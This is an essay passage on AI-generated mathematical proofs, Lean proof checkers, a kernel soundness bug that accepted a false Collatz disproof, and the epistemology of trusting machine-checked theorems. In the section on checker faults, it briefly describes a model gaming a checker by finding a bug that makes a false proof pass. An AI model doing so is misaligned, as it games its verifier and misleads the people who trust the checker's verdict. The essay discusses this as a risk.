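Checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 221 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 13 × 17 is 221, even if the factors were a guess. Suppose a model proposes a million proofs, of which 1,000 are sound, and the checker wrongly accepts one in a million unsound proofs. It will then accept about 1,001 proofs, all but one of them sound. The model still has to find a proof, but the checker determines whether an accepted proof can be trusted.

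A model with a checker outputs either "proved" or nothing, whereas the machine that sorts sentences into "valid" and "invalid" always gives an answer. The model therefore has only one label, like the machine stuck on "valid". But a false statement has no sound proof, so if the checker is correct, the label will never appear for one. When nothing appears, the statement may be false or the search may have failed.

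### Language models and simple logic

Language models do surprisingly badly on some logical questions that an easy procedure can answer. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Chen, Yan and colleagues gave four small models questions like this one: A is true, B is false, and C is "not A or not B", so is C true? The machine that sorts sentences has to try every combination of truth and falsehood, but here the question supplies the combination. The models had to answer without writing out any working.

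The questions came in pairs that differed in one fact and had opposite answers. A model that always answered "true" would never get both questions in a pair right, and one that guessed at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Right, facts given first | Right, formula given first | Both of a pair right, facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
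| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 66.7% | 35.1% |

Chen and colleagues then replaced the models' activations for each part of the question with averages. The facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the final query in late layers, even when the formula came first in the prompt. This is evidence of an orderly process, but many methods, including faulty ones, would use the information in that order. The analysis also covers only pairs that the models got entirely right, so it doesn't explain the errors.

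The order of the prompt makes no difference to a correct procedure for these questions, but changing it lowered the Qwen models' scores by about 13 points. None of the four models meets the implementation condition here, although a child could follow the algorithm. For local smoothing, OpenAI's models had a checker but no complete algorithm.

### When the checker is wrong

Checkers can have faults too. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Any statement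 can be proved from a contradiction, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the disproof, because Kumar had used a version with a different bug. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. His warning is fair, but nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the disproof.

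The case matters because I assumed that a checker's mistakes are random when I gave the figure of one mistake in a million. A model that searches for anything the checker will accept might find a bug instead of a proof, and a more capable model would be better at finding bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) has not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked to.

Breitner also supervised the development of a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. People used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as de Moura acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton call this kind of regress one of three fatal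 weaknesses in automated proof.

The possibility of a fault in the proof checker is a weakness only if knowledge requires certainty at every level, and we don't require that of knowledge gained by eyesight. The checker only has to work, and using separate checkers with different designs makes it less likely that a fault will go unnoticed.

### What changed overnight

On 18 October, the models had a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Even if it was sound, their answer could have been lucky, just as Morton's amateur was lucky to find a sound proof when a fallacious one would have satisfied him equally well. Whether the models knew the theorem that day depends on how well they could tell good proofs from bad ones.

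The 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October provide some evidence about this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean versions "could have issues". By mid-November, OpenAI or its readers had found a sign error that led to the retraction of three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean versions. That rate is low, but this may be mainly because so few people had read the papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thought that almost nobody yet understood any of the proofs.

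By 19 October, a fallacious proof would no longer have been enough, because the checker would have rejected it. The models and checker together therefore did not depend on the amateur's kind of luck. They meet the weakened condition because they carry out a procedure that gives no wrong answers, and the answer results from that procedure. This combination seems the best candidate for a machine that knew the theorem. We already say that people know the results of long multiplications they could do only on paper.

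It is less clear that the model by itself knew the theorem. If it received the result of the check during its run, it could use that result until the run ended. But its weights would not change, so in a new conversation the same model would have no trace of the proof unless somebody supplied it or trained the model further. The lasting record is in the files, which have no beliefs and so cannot know the theorem.

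People who read the announcement can know the theorem by relying on the checker, much as they rely on a calculator. Their belief has a causal link of the kind Goldman wanted, because the files caused the checker to accept the proof and its acceptance caused the belief. But the link leads back to a derivation in a computer, which leaves open Benacerraf's question about what connects a derivation with mathematical facts. People still need the mathematical premise that Lean's axioms are true and that its rules lead from truths only to truths.

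### Whether people can know a theorem they have not followed

Philosophers had this argument long before Lean. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning go through all of it, so accepting it meant trusting an experiment. He concluded that people knew the four-colour theorem only from experience, unlike earlier theorems. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. He thought an appeal to a computer has much the same form.

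Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way to find out whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that ordinary proofs also depend on experience, since mathematicians trust their own calculations and those of colleagues. Both replies seem right. A person who checks a 500-page proof has to trust their memory of page 10 when they reach page 400.

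Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and argued that people can know a theorem from a computer proof without experience forming part of their justification. They need their eyes to read the result, just as they do to read a proof on paper. Burge held that people are entitled to accept an apparently intelligible message from a rational source unless they have a reason for doubt. The false disproof of Collatz gives them such a reason. The remedy is to run newer checkers and compare the results, which looks much like testing an instrument, so Tymoczko has a point about how people deal with bugs. On either view readers can know the theorem, but Burge and Tymoczko disagree about what kind of knowledge it is.

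Some mathematicians set a higher standard for knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but regards this as an appeal to authority and does not claim to know the results before studying them. By that standard, though, most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite.

DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. This process misses some errors. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 of the many papers that make up the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. But all the errors were minor and correctable, so the process had still led mathematicians to the right theorem.

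DeMillo and Lipton are more convincing when they separate solving a problem from understanding it. OpenAI calls its own manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Wang's paper explains some of what the checker's verdict leaves out, such as where the exponent 2n/(n − 1) comes from. The proof solves an equation involving a determinant, which here behaves like a product of n factors. A fixed background supplies one factor. The other n − 1 turn a density μ into a "depth" of about μ^(1/(n−1)), and multiplying the depth by the density gives μ^(n/(n−1)). Since μ measures the square of the wave, the result is the wave to the power 2n/(n − 1). A reader who follows this learns something about why the theorem is true that the verdict alone doesn't provide.

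### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A checker establishes the statement that someone wrote in Lean, which may not be the statement they meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but an obvious way to write it in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

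This mistake is harmless in practice, since nobody can prove the false version. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. If someone tried to exclude zero but wrote a < 0 instead of a > 0, the statement would apply to no numbers, because none of the numbers in question is less than zero. Lean would then accept a very short proof of it.

The formal statement of local smoothing could go wrong in a similar way. According to the theorem, for each choice of n, p and a small allowance ε, a single constant limits the size of every wave. If the formal statement allowed a different constant for each wave, anyone could prove it by choosing a large enough constant each time. In Wang's version the constant depends only on n, p and ε, and a person who wants to know what OpenAI's models proved has to check whether the same is true in the Lean statement.

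Reading a statement can be a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of all the exceptional groups. He thinks the existence of the proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the statement false.

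Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. In December, OpenAI's models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. This required one exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean checked that counterexample but not the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

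The written proof can differ from the formal one even when the statements agree. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a difference in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the argument in the paper is correct. For local smoothing, the check on 19 October therefore could not by itself show that the models had known the theorem on the 18th. If the written proof had contained a gap that the Lean version repaired, the models would have been right on the 18th but would have had no good reason for their answer until the 19th.

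Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a faithful translation, but the result doesn't establish how often a good translator succeeds. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks in May 2026 was full of errors, but that experts accepted Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem in September.

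Recent models still change which cases a theorem covers when they restate it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Without Morphisms*, asked seven models to restate theorems in the language of a neighbouring field. When the new language was more general, 60.6% of the restatements covered more cases than the original. For instance, every vector space has a basis, a set of building blocks for its elements, but this becomes false if "vector space" is replaced with the more general "module". When the new language was more specific, 28.3% of the restatements covered fewer cases. Both the originals and the restatements were in prose, and the rates may be different in Lean, which requires assumptions that prose leaves implicit to be written down. But covering too few cases would be the worse mistake in Lean, because a checker will reject every proof of a statement that is too broad to be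 true, while it will accept a sound proof of one that is too narrow.
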